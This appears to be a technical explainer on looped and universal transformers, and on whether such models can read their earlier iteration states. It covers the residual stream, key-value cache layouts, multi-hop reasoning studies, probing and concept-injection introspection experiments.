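# Access to earlier iteration states in looped and universal transformers

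## Looped transformers and three senses of access

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times over a piece of text before it predicts the next word, and each run starts from the previous run's output. Nearly all large language models use the ordinary transformer, which runs each layer once. Many researchers hold that such a model cannot process what its own later layers have worked out, a claim called the feedforward barrier. In most looped transformers, however, the output of the last looped layer goes back to the first. Whether this lets the model read its own earlier computation depends on the design of the loop and on which of at least three senses of "read" is meant.

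### Layers, the residual stream and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the looped model Huginn-0125, each vector has 5,280 numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates them. A layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

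Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. If X is a table with one row per token, a layer does this:

X̂ = X + Attn(X), then X′ = X̂ + MLP(X̂)

The running vectors between layers make up the residual stream. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the same way. Real models also rescale the numbers at various points, which the two formulas leave out. Because each layer adds to the stream, what layer 3 wrote can still be there at layer 30, unless a layer in between has cancelled it or later additions have swamped it.

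Attention multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores how well a token's query matches the key of each token up to and including itself by taking their dot product, then divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's update is the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, Attn(X) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Attention excludes later tokens so that a prediction never depends on the words it is supposed to predict.

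After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't depend on later tokens, so they would be the same on every run. The software therefore stores them in the key-value cache and computes only the new token's keys and values. Each layer has its own entries in the cache. At the new token, attention in layer 5 reads the keys and values that layer 5 computed at earlier tokens, not those computed by layer 6 or above.

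### What the loop changes

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a blog essay, has a handy miniature. Take a model with four layers and let it run layers 2 and 3 three times. The order is then 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes eight layer runs from four sets of weights. Layers 2 and 3 are the shared block, and each trip through them is an iteration. In symbols:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

F is the shared block. The iteration state h(t) holds one vector per token, and e is the input before the loop begins (in the miniature, the output of layer 1). The layers before the loop are called the prelude, and those after it the coda. Some models have neither.

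*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues), which introduced Huginn-0125, fills h(0) with random noise, so all information about the text enters through e. The block receives e again at every iteration, a practice known as input recall or input injection. The model concatenates h(t) and e, which doubles the length of each vector, and a learned matrix maps the result back to the normal length. Adding the two worked equally well in small models, but concatenation worked best at scale.

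Without input recall, the formula becomes h(t+1) = F(h(t)), with the token vectors as h(0), and later iterations have access to the prompt only as encoded in the states at the current and earlier tokens. A model with input recall can compute the same result from the prompt twice, so when a result from iteration 2 seems to reappear at iteration 9, the model may have kept it or recomputed it.

In the usual design, the key-value cache does not connect one iteration to the next either. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a layer receives different vectors on its second run, so it produces different keys and values, which need their own space in the cache. Attention at iteration 2 therefore reads what iteration 2 computed at earlier tokens. At any single token, only h(t) passes from one iteration to the next, so earlier states such as h(t−1) are available only through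 what h(t) retains of them. Some research designs, including Dreamer, ARLoop and InfiLoop, store earlier iterations so that later ones can read them.

### Fixed points, orbits and contractions

Three terms help describe what happens when a loop applies the same function repeatedly. A fixed point is a state that the block maps to itself, h = F(h, e), so further iterations don't change it. An orbit is a set of states that the loop cycles through without settling on one. A contraction is a function that brings any two states closer together by at least a constant factor each time it is applied.

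As an example, suppose h and e are single numbers instead of vectors, and let F(h, e) = h/2 + e, with e = 1. Starting from 0, the loop gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3 and also approaches 2. The function is a contraction that halves the gap between the two runs at each iteration, so after ten iterations a gap of 10 has shrunk to about 0.01. Now let F(h, e) = e − h, with e still 1. Starting from 0, the loop gives 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, which is an orbit of two states.

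After many iterations of the contraction, the value at limited precision no longer shows whether the run began at 0 or at 10. Geiping and colleagues wanted something similar. They chose the random start and the input recall partly because earlier work had found that the combination promotes path independence, where the final state depends on the input and not on the starting state or the route. Path independence makes a loop stable and lets it run for more iterations than it did in training. It also means that if a researcher altered the state at iteration 2, the change would be gone by the end, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the model can look back at iteration 2.

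Blayney and colleagues prove that when the whole block reaches a fixed point, every layer inside it reaches its own fixed point, and these may differ between layers. When they do, the residual stream still changes from layer to layer within an iteration, but it goes through the same cycle of vectors each time. This cycle differs from an orbit in the sense above, where the state at the end of the block changes from one iteration to the next.

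### From the Universal Transformer to current models

Dehghani and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 as the Universal Transformer, which applies a single layer repeatedly and can vary the number of iterations by token. As Raschka describes it, a small trained function gives each token a halting probability at every step, and the token stops looping once the sum of those probabilities passes a threshold. Recurrent neural networks had long reused weights from one word to the next, but the Universal Transformer reuses them in depth, on the same word.

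Most of the evidence on what happens inside a loop comes from four later model families. The largest model among them is Huginn-0125, with 3.5 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues trained it on 800 billion tokens and drew the number of iterations at random for each training sequence. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight iterations, so the early iterations of a long run received no direct gradient. ByteDance's Ouro models have no prelude, coda or input recall. Their training loss sums the prediction error over the iterations, while Huginn's uses only the final output. ByteDance made the 2.6B version by duplicating the 1.4B version's layers partway through training. Retrofitted Llama is Meta's pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, which researchers later converted to a looped model. Parcae is a set of small models whose builders constrained how each state carries over to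 the next, to keep the loop stable.

The figures below come from Blayney and colleagues, except the layer count of Ouro 2.6B, which Raschka gives. The last column multiplies them out.

| Model | Parameters | Layers before / in / after the loop | Iterations in training | Input recall | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5B | 2 / 4 / 2 | 32 | yes | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4B | 0 / 24 / 0 | 4 | no | 96 |
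| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6B | 0 / 48 / 0 | 4 | no | 192 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1B | 4 / 6 / 4 | 32 | yes | 200 |
| Parcae | 0.14B to 0.77B | 2 / 2 / 2 to 6 / 6 / 6 | 8 | yes | 20 to 60 |

The models in the table differ greatly in how many layers make up one iteration. An iteration of Ouro 2.6B runs 48 layers, as many as a fairly large ordinary model has in total, while an iteration of Huginn runs four. The state after iteration 3 is therefore much closer to finished in Ouro than in Huginn.

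Models in practical use loop far less. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs a stack of 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers found that more passes brought little improvement and made training slower and more expensive. They also tried sharing one key-value cache between the two passes, which halved the cache's size but made the model worse.

Loopie, a pair of models with 20 billion and 6 billion parameters, also stops at two iterations. Its developers, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), explain in *Loop the Loopies!* that loop counts stay low because running a model N times multiplies pretraining compute by N, and the same compute could usually train a model N times larger, which would perform better. By their accounting, Ouro 2.6B, with its four iterations, should be compared with an ordinary model of 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112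 billion. Loopie compensates by storing fewer layers, which saves memory and speeds up training, and using the savings to train a bigger model.

Loopie also loops in an unusual order. It runs layers 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, whereas Ouro runs 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Gao and colleagues found that Loopie's order trailed the usual one early in training and overtook it after about 1.2 trillion tokens. This order does not fit the formula with a single block F for the whole stack, because each layer loops separately and the output of layer 3 never returns to layer 1. So a looped transformer can work well without sending anything from its later layers back to its earlier ones.

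### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, the most discussed model in this group. Shortly before the model came out in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that it uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the article likened OpenAI's approach to Huginn's.

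Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the reporting was confused. He put the depth of Astra's computation, the number of steps that must run one after another to produce a token, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This neither confirms nor denies that Astra loops, since, as Raschka notes, a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but in September he still called the story a rumor without official confirmation.

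Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, a Fortune article, goes further. It presents the looping as fact and reports that Pachocki and colleagues said OpenAI limited its extent. That would amount to an admission that the model loops, but Kahn quotes no words from Pachocki to that effect, and the forum post attributes the claim about limits to The Information. Kahn also reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. The article's claim that looping matches standard models with 50 to 90 percent less computing power is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' accounting, since a loop reduces the number of stored weights but still has to do the arithmetic for every layer run.

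The specific numbers given for Astra are even less reliable. The forum post's "three to four loops" is a guess, and Astral Codex Ten's 180 layers is an illustration. Astra's looping is unconfirmed, and outsiders don't have the weights or a description of the loop, so Astra provides no evidence on whether a looped model can read its earlier iterations.

### Decodable, used, reportable

Suppose a looped model computes 3 × 4 + 5 by producing the 12 in iteration 2 and adding the 5 in iteration 3. This example is invented, and real models may divide the work quite differently. What would it take for the model to have access to that 12?

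In the weakest sense of access, an outsider can decode the information from the model's states. A researcher collects the states after iteration 2 on many such sums, trains a small classifier called a probe to predict the intermediate product from them, and finds that the probe gives 12 for the example sum. Blayney and colleagues used a similar method on multiple-choice science questions. They froze each model, averaged its vectors over all the tokens of a question and one candidate answer, and trained a linear probe for each run of each layer to score the candidates. In Huginn, the probes' accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first ten iterations and then leveled off. The later states evidently contain more information about the right answer that a linear map can extract. But the probe is not part of Huginn, and Huginn itself need not extract this information.

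A stronger sense of access requires later computation to use the information. For the sum, we could test this by replacing the 12 in the state with a 20 and checking whether the answer changes from 17 to 25. Huginn's benchmark scores provide cruder evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Geiping and colleagues' finished model solved none with a single iteration and about 35 to 42 percent with 32, depending on the scoring rule. If the block ignored the state it receives and worked from e alone, every iteration would return the same result, and the two scores would be equal. So the block uses the incoming state, but the scores don't show which part it uses or whether anything from iteration 3 still matters at iteration 30.

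The strongest sense of access is that the model can report the information. For example, when asked what it got before adding the 5, it answers 12. A correct answer proves little by itself, because the model could multiply 3 by 4 again. The answer counts as a report only if it depends on the earlier state. Concept injection avoids this problem. A researcher adds a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, to the state at one iteration and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. The prompt doesn't mention bread, so the model can't get the right answer by recomputing it from the prompt.

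A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. If all the later matrices multiply a component of a vector to almost nothing, a probe will still pick it up, but the model's output will be the same with or without it. A model can also use information that it can't report, much as people catch balls using speed estimates they couldn't state as numbers. The 12 can steer the arithmetic to 17 even if no pathway leads from it to words about an intermediate result, and training that rewards only the right next token does little to encourage such a pathway.

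The implications mostly hold in the other direction, from report to use and from use to detection by a probe. A genuine report is a later computation that uses the state, and a computation can only use information that is present. But a probe may be too simple to find information that the next layers extract easily. When a probe finds nothing, the model may still use the information, or even be able to report it.

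## Why a feedforward transformer is said to be unable to read its own computation

In an ordinary transformer, a layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, at its own token or earlier ones. Higher layers can affect it only through the tokens the model generates. The feedforward barrier is the claim that the model therefore cannot read its own computation, though people who defend this claim mean different things by it.

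### What each layer can read

Write v(ℓ, i) for the vector at token i after layer ℓ, and L for the number of layers. v(0, i) is the vector that the model looks up for the token itself. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two channels that carry information from token to token:

Attention: v(ℓ, i) → v(ℓ+1, j), for every token i up to and including j

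Emitted token: v(L, i) → probabilities → token i+1 → v(0, i+1)

Through the first channel, layer 10 at token 50 can read layer 9's output at tokens 1 to 50, including whatever remains from layers 1 to 8. It cannot read the output of layer 10 or any higher layer at token 49. The second channel runs from the top of the stack back to the bottom, but it carries only a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, a token conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, while the vector it is computed from holds thousands of numbers in a large model.

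The top layer is the extreme case. No later layer can attend to v(L, i), so the model can use that vector only to choose the next token.

When a transformer generates text, layer 40 has finished with token 49 before token 50 begins, but layer 1 at token 50 still can't read layer 40's result. The blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers* that this restriction helps in training, where the whole text is available from the start. The hardware can run layer 1 on all the tokens at once, then layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 at token 50 needed the result of layer 40 at token 49, token 50 would have to wait for token 49, which would have to wait for token 48, all the way back to the first token. Older recurrent networks have to wait like this, and nostalgebraist thinks that avoiding it probably accounts for most of the transformer's advantage over them.

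### A second fact that comes too early

To complete the prompt "The capital of the country where Picasso was born is", the model has to combine the facts that Picasso was born in Spain and that Spain's capital is Madrid. Researchers call each step a hop, and they call Spain, which the prompt never mentions, the bridge entity.

Suppose layer 12 of a 32-layer model stores the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain (the layer numbers are invented). If Spain emerges at the Picasso token in layer 8, attention in layers 9 to 12 can carry it to the last token, where the MLP of layer 12 turns "capital" and "Spain" into Madrid. If Spain emerges only in layer 18, layer 12 can't use it at either token, because layer 12 reads only the output of layer 11. The model then fails even though it contains both facts, unless training has stored a second copy of the Madrid fact above layer 18.

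The model could also write the word "Spain" first. The word then enters at the first layer and reaches layer 12 in time to be used. Chain of thought, the practice of writing out intermediate steps, gets around the rule in this way. The 17 bits a token can carry are enough to name a country.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this failure in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They excluded any question that a model could still answer with the song or the word "performer" removed, since the model might have used a shortcut.

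To find the layer where Lennon emerges, they used Patchscopes, which copies a state from the question into a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity the state encodes. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, bridge entities like Lennon first became readable at layer 7.7 on average, at the last token of the song title. Answers became readable at layer 16.9, at the end of the question. These figures cover questions the model got right, and Patchscopes found the bridge in only 49 percent of them.

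Biran and colleagues then tested back-patching on questions where a model answered each hop correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. They recorded the state at one token in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, replaced the state at the same token in an earlier layer with the recorded one, and let the run continue. This allowed layers that had run before the later result was computed to process it. For 32 to 66 percent of these questions, depending on the model and the token, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

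| Model | Layers | Layer where the bridge emerges, right answers | Same, wrong answers | Failures that some back-patch at the last token fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

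The last column gives an upper bound. A 32-layer model offers nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and one hit among them counts as a success, so some of the rescues may be luck. Biran and colleagues say back-patching is not a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use. The two middle columns also fit the paper's title only in part. The bridge comes three layers later on wrong answers in LLaMA 3 8B, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Still, back-patching adds no weights or facts, so where it works for the reason the argument gives, the model already had the information it needed, but the order of its layers kept it from combining it.

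### Does a model really go hop by hop?

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) studies models on questions with up to four hops, such as naming the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of someone. Shallow layers handled the first bridge entities and deeper layers handled the later ones. Interventions on the states in these layers showed that the final answer depended on those states. If every hop takes up some layers, a long enough chain will need more layers than the model has.

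*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) clearly demonstrates the missing second copy. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, so they controlled everything the model saw. The model learned all the individual facts, but its training included two-hop questions about only some of them. It eventually answered new two-hop questions well if the second fact had served as a second hop in training, but its accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued, if that fact had appeared only on its own.

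Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on two-hop questions to what the upper layers learn from single facts. By layer 5, the lower layers have already found the answer to a one-hop question, so the upper layers only need to convert it into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced almost all of what the upper layers did. On a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity and must look up the second fact themselves, which training on single facts did not teach them to do. When the researchers trained the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal states instead of words, accuracy on the questions the model had failed rose substantially. Running the same four layers twice also fixed the problem.

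In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) instead trace many failures to a late stage where the model extracts the answer and competing candidates interfere with the right one. Yet their remedy lets lower layers attend to higher-layer states at other tokens, which a standard feedforward transformer can't do. With it, a one-layer transformer matched a two-layer one, and four large models improved on five reasoning datasets. An added attention mechanism might also help for other reasons, so these gains don't show which diagnosis is right.

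*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the view that transformers resolve the hops of a question in a strict chain. It applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge became readable before the final answer, as expected. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject's token, around layer 5.6.

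Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers recall a broad set of associated entities, often including the answer, and that attention in deeper layers picks one. If so, a model that resolves the bridge entity late may still answer correctly, because it may not use the bridge entity at all. The model does not necessarily use an answer at layer 4 just because Patchscopes can read it there, but Liu and colleagues' interventions on the shallow states did affect the final choice. Their proposal does not change the reading rule, but it weakens the inference that a model failed on two hops because it resolved the first hop too late.

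### The reply from the key-value cache

A popular account of the barrier goes much further than Biran and colleagues did. In this account, a language model keeps nothing it computed at earlier tokens and starts each new token from the text alone, so when it describes how it arrived at an earlier sentence, it can only be guessing from the sentence.

The online writer Janus answered this claim in 2025 by pointing to the key-value cache. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument. The stored keys and values are projections of the residual stream, so later tokens read internal state rather than text. Discarding the cache and recomputing it makes no difference, because the states come out the same.

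Janus also counted the routes. Start from the stored keys and values of one token at some layer, and go to the attention n layers up and m tokens later. Each of the n + 1 layers on the way can move the information forward by any number of tokens, including none, as long as the moves add up to m. The number of ways to do that is

C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! n!)

Information moving one layer up and two tokens ahead can take three routes: it can move two tokens in the lower layer, two in the upper layer, or one in each. For ten layers and ten tokens, there are 184,756 routes. The number of routes doesn't measure capacity, because they all pass through the same vectors and much of what they carry is redundant, but a single open route is enough to refute the claim that none exists.

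Models do use these routes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a concept only to the cached states of an earlier turn, and the model could sometimes detect it afterwards. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) also reports that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations.

The cache can't carry information from a later layer to an earlier one, because every step of the 184,756 routes stays at the same layer or moves to a later one. If the model worked out something important at layer 30 of token 5, layers 1 to 30 at token 500 still run without it. nostalgebraist describes the resulting trade-off, in which early layers get data the model has barely processed but have many layers after them to work on it, while late layers get well-processed data with few layers left to use it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found a similar shortage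 of remaining layers within a single run, where a model could locate a disturbance planted in its first few layers but not one planted at layer 15 or later.

### A strong and a weak barrier

The strong barrier is the claim that a feedforward model has access only to the text, not to its own earlier computation. The weak barrier is the claim that early layers can't reuse what late layers have produced.

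The strong barrier is false except for the output of the last layer, which no attention layer reads. The weak barrier applies to every model with the standard design. Training cannot remove it, but a trained model can work around it by storing facts twice, doing lookups in earlier layers, or writing intermediate results out as tokens.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to the strong barrier by a different argument. It defines true introspection as a system running a model of its own self-modeling, nested to any depth. A single pass through a fixed number of layers can't do that, so it can't introspect. The inference is valid, but it depends entirely on a definition that people would also fail to meet, since no system with finite resources can nest to any depth. A model doesn't need this kind of recursion to compute 3 × 4 + 5 and later read back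 the intermediate result, 12.

How much the weak barrier matters depends on the task, so it is harder to estimate. It may matter little when the model can look everything up again in the prompt, and should matter most when each step needs the result of the step before.

### State that climbs the stack

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, make this case in general form. Many tasks require a model to keep track of a state s that changes with each input x:

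s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

The state might be a character's location, or the numbers that remain possible in a guessing game. To compute s(t), some layer has to read s(t−1), which by the reading rule must lie in a lower layer. So s(1) might be in layer 5, s(2) in layer 6 and s(3) in layer 7. The state moves up at least one layer with each input, until no higher layer is left to hold the next update. Long before that, the shallow layers can no longer read the current state and keep using an outdated one.

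Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first advised on footwear for a river bank, but when asked whether he would find an ATM there, it said this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues connect this to an earlier experiment by Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun on Gemma 2 9B, in which the vector for "bank" was ambiguous in the shallow layers and represented a river bank only in deeper ones. When the model processes the question about the ATM, its shallow layers have access only to the ambiguous vector. They associate banks with ATMs and start computing an answer before the resolved meaning is available.

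Another example from Mozer and colleagues is weaker evidence. Asked to think of a number from 1 to 100, Gemini 3 Fast answered that it was lower than 60, lower than 41 and higher than 70. The model failed to track state, but all its earlier replies were in the prompt, where shallow layers could read them. In a second game, Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its written reasoning and then answered "lower" to a guess of 42. The number was in the token stream this time, as Mozer and colleagues point out, so a barrier between layers can't explain the mistake.

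They also grant that a transformer often doesn't need a separate layer for each step. Finding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s takes one step per digit if the model updates a running answer. But a transformer can compute the answer for adjacent pairs in the first layer, groups of four in the second and groups of eight in the third, so ten layers cover 1,024 digits. This works when the updates combine into a simpler function, though proofs that such solutions exist don't guarantee that training finds them. A state can also have parts, such as the locations of two characters, that the model updates separately.

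Tirosh and colleagues tested LIFT, a model with a channel from the top of the stack to the bottom. Along with each token, LIFT receives the probabilities it gave its leading candidates for that token, so the next run starts with far more than 17 bits of information. During most of training, a separate, already trained model supplies these probabilities in advance, which keeps training parallel.

The test task was to apply a sequence of rearrangements to five objects and name the final arrangement. In theory, a standard transformer needs a number of layers for this task that grows at least logarithmically with sequence length. A two-layer transformer solved sequences of up to 6 steps but was at chance from 12 on, even with eight times the training. A two-layer LIFT with a recurrent teacher solved every length in the training range, up to 16, and was 96 percent accurate at 32 steps and 65 percent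 at 64. With a teacher that failed beyond 8 steps, LIFT solved sequences of up to 12 steps but failed outside the training range. So the channel helps even with poor training signals, but the model learns to carry a state indefinitely only if it is trained on signals that demonstrate this.

The effect is smaller on real text than in the two-layer toy model. Tirosh and colleagues also trained language models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters. LIFT beat ordinary transformers trained on the same amount of text, and it matched or somewhat beat those trained with the same total computation. The largest gains came on sums with several operands and on continuing patterns, where one would expect the weak barrier to matter.

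In a looped model, the weak barrier no longer holds in the same form at a single token, but Mozer and colleagues don't think looping solves the problem of state. The state at one token must still be computed in an earlier layer run than the state at the next, so looping only adds depth. By that reasoning, a block of four layers that runs 32 times allows at most about 128 state updates instead of four.

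## What each iteration receives from the ones before

Looping lifts the weak barrier between iterations, when the output of the block's last layer becomes the input of its first. If the 32 layers in the Picasso example form a shared block, "Spain" may still emerge too late for layer 12 to use in iteration 1, but layer 12 can use it when it runs again in iteration 2. The model needs neither a second copy of the fact about Madrid nor the word "Spain" in the text.

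### One state passes between iterations

Since only the newest state passes on, layer 1 of iteration 3 can use only the information from h(1) that iteration 2 left unchanged or copied into h(2). Attention normally can't read h(1) directly either. *Think-at-Hard* (Fu, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for looped transformers, which is that attention reads only states from the current iteration, even at the token's own position. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) describes the carried state as the only channel between iterations in his looped version of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

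Shapiro's training task shows that such a state may need to hold very little. The prompt contains a scrambled list of rules (Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve, Eve passes to Kai) and the question of who comes three steps after Ben. Shapiro trained the model to take one step per iteration, so that the state encodes Max after iteration 1, Eve after iteration 2 and Kai after iteration 3. To take the next step, the block needs only the current name and the rules, which are in the prompt, so once it has Eve, it no longer needs Max. The state could still hold Max, but Shapiro graded only the current name during training. If someone then asked who comes one step after Ben, the easiest way for the model to answer would be to look up Ben in the rules again.

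Designs differ in how h(t) enters the next iteration. In Ouro it goes in unchanged: Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, define the model as one stack of layers applied again and again to its own output. Shapiro's model mixes the state with the prelude's output p:

u = h + g(Wₚp + Wₛh − h)

Here Wₚ and Wₛ are learned matrices and g is a learned gate. With g near 0, the old state passes through almost unchanged, and with g at 1 the mixture replaces it. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier design that passes much less information between iterations. It converts the state into next-token probabilities and feeds back the average of the word vectors, weighted by those probabilities. Anything in the state that doesn't affect the probabilities is lost at the end of each iteration.

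No layer of the looped block reads the output of a token's last iteration. In Huginn, h(32) goes to the two coda layers. In Ouro, h(4) goes to the output head, which turns it into word probabilities, and to a small exit gate that determines whether looping stops. The block's cache doesn't hold h(4) either, since layer 1 computed its last keys and values from h(3). So h(4), a vector of 2,048 numbers, can influence later tokens only through the word the model picks, which conveys at most about 15.6 bits with Ouro's vocabulary of 49,152 entries. With a fifth iteration, the block would read h(4) but not h(5). An ordinary transformer has the same limit, since none of its layers read the top layer's output.

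### Three ways to cache earlier tokens

Other tokens are a different matter, because what an iteration can read there depends on which keys and values the software keeps.

| Cache | What iteration t reads at an earlier token |
|---|---|
| Separate cache for each iteration | Keys and values from iteration t |
| First iteration only | Keys and values from iteration 1 |
| Final iteration only | Keys and values from the last iteration |

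Models usually keep a separate cache for each iteration. For Ouro 1.4B, this takes 768 KiB per token, four times what a single cache would need, according to *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026). Separate caches also keep the weak barrier between tokens. Iteration 1 at token 50 can read only token 49's keys and values from iteration 1, even though all four iterations at token 49 have already finished.

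Separate caches, by contrast, preserve a record of every iteration. The keys and values from iteration 2 at token 5 stay in memory for the rest of the text, and every later token can read them during its own iteration 2. A later token could pick up an early result this way and carry it forward in its own state. The model would have to identify the result as needed by iteration 2, because attention at iteration 3 reads a different cache. If token 5 leaves the loop early, it produces no keys and values for the remaining iterations, and the software typically fills those slots with copies of its last ones.

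*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the second arrangement as a way to save memory and time in a model that gives some tokens more iterations than others. Every iteration reads the keys and values that earlier tokens produced in iteration 1, so later iterations at those tokens contribute nothing to attention inside the loop. With up to three iterations and the same training compute, average accuracy on six benchmarks was slightly lower, at 41.9 percent against 42.6 percent with separate caches. Since later iterations skip computing new keys and values, a token's attention to its own position presumably reads iteration 1 as well. If so, iteration 3 receives information directly from iteration 1, bypassing h(2).

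Models that weren't trained to reuse the first iteration's cache lose accuracy when they do. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the first iteration's cache for the tokens Ouro generated, its score on GSM8K math problems fell from 78.92 to 18.73 percent. *UpLoop* (2026) reports a smaller drop in a model with three iterations. Reusing iteration 1's cache in both later iterations lowered the average score from 58.07 to 55.50, while reusing iteration 2's cache in iteration 3 lowered it only to 58.04. The states in iterations 2 and 3 were similar, but those in iteration 1 were quite different.

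### Reading the final iteration from the start

A final-iteration cache lets information travel from late layers at one token to early layers at later tokens. In iteration 1, layer 1 at token 50 reads the keys and values that layer 1 last computed at token 49. In a model with four iterations, those are computed from h(3), the output of the whole stack after three passes. This resembles the top-to-bottom channel that LIFT adds to an ordinary transformer, but LIFT trains with its channel. Ouro and Huginn were not trained this way, because parallel training computes iteration 1 at token 50 before iteration 4 at token 49. Developers usually switch to the final-iteration cache after training to save memory, and hope that the block still works well with it.

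Whether an iteration can access the states of earlier ones depends on the model. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, measured GSM8K accuracy with several cache layouts. In the single-cache layout, each iteration overwrites the keys and values of the one before, so later tokens can attend only to those from the final iteration.

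| Cache layout | Ouro 1.4B, 4 iterations | Huginn, 16 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each iteration | 78.09% | 30.93% |
| One cache, overwritten each iteration | 0.23% | 32.52% |
| First iteration separate, the rest share one | 72.40% | 32.83% |

The Ouro result conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' own result of 78.85 percent with only the final iteration's cache. Their test kept all four caches for the prompt and shared the final one across iterations only for generated tokens. When they shared it for the prompt too, accuracy fell by more than ten points. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the conflict, but note that their own loss was far larger than ten points. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) also finds that the prompt matters. Its method kept full caches only for the most recent 16 or 64 tokens, so Ouro had to read at least 80 percent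 of each prompt from the final iteration's cache. It finished none of 24 answers with the smaller window and two with the larger, compared with 23 with full caches. The size of the loss varies across the tests, but in all of them Ouro's early iterations needed the prompt's caches from those iterations.

Huginn works with the shared cache and sometimes does better with it. When Schwethelm and colleagues cut its loop to nine iterations, it solved 12.43 percent of the problems with separate caches and 25.25 percent with one shared cache. This is likely because iteration 1 then reads earlier tokens after nine iterations instead of one, so the current token starts with more fully processed context. If that is right, Huginn can use the late results of earlier tokens in its early layers without being trained to do so.

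The usual explanation for the difference between the two models is that Huginn's states settle down over the iterations and Ouro's don't. If the keys and values hardly change, it matters little which iteration they come from. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) reports that sharing them across iterations in Koi-4B cuts the cache for a 128,000-token request from 7.5 to 3.0 GiB at four iterations and keeps most of the benefit of looping. Sharing saves memory by discarding the keys and values from earlier iterations at earlier tokens. For example, a later token can then use information from iteration 2 at token 5 only if that information survived into the last iteration.

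### How much of an earlier state can survive

Huginn's random start gives a clean way to ask how long a state lasts. Since h(0) is noise, the prompt reveals nothing about it, and any trace of it in h(10) must have come through the loop. Let I(h(0); h(t) | e) stand for the mutual information between h(0) and h(t) given the input, which measures how much h(t) narrows down h(0) for someone who already has e. Given e, the block computes h(t+1) from h(t) alone, and therefore

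I(h(0); h(t+1) | e) ≤ I(h(0); h(t) | e)

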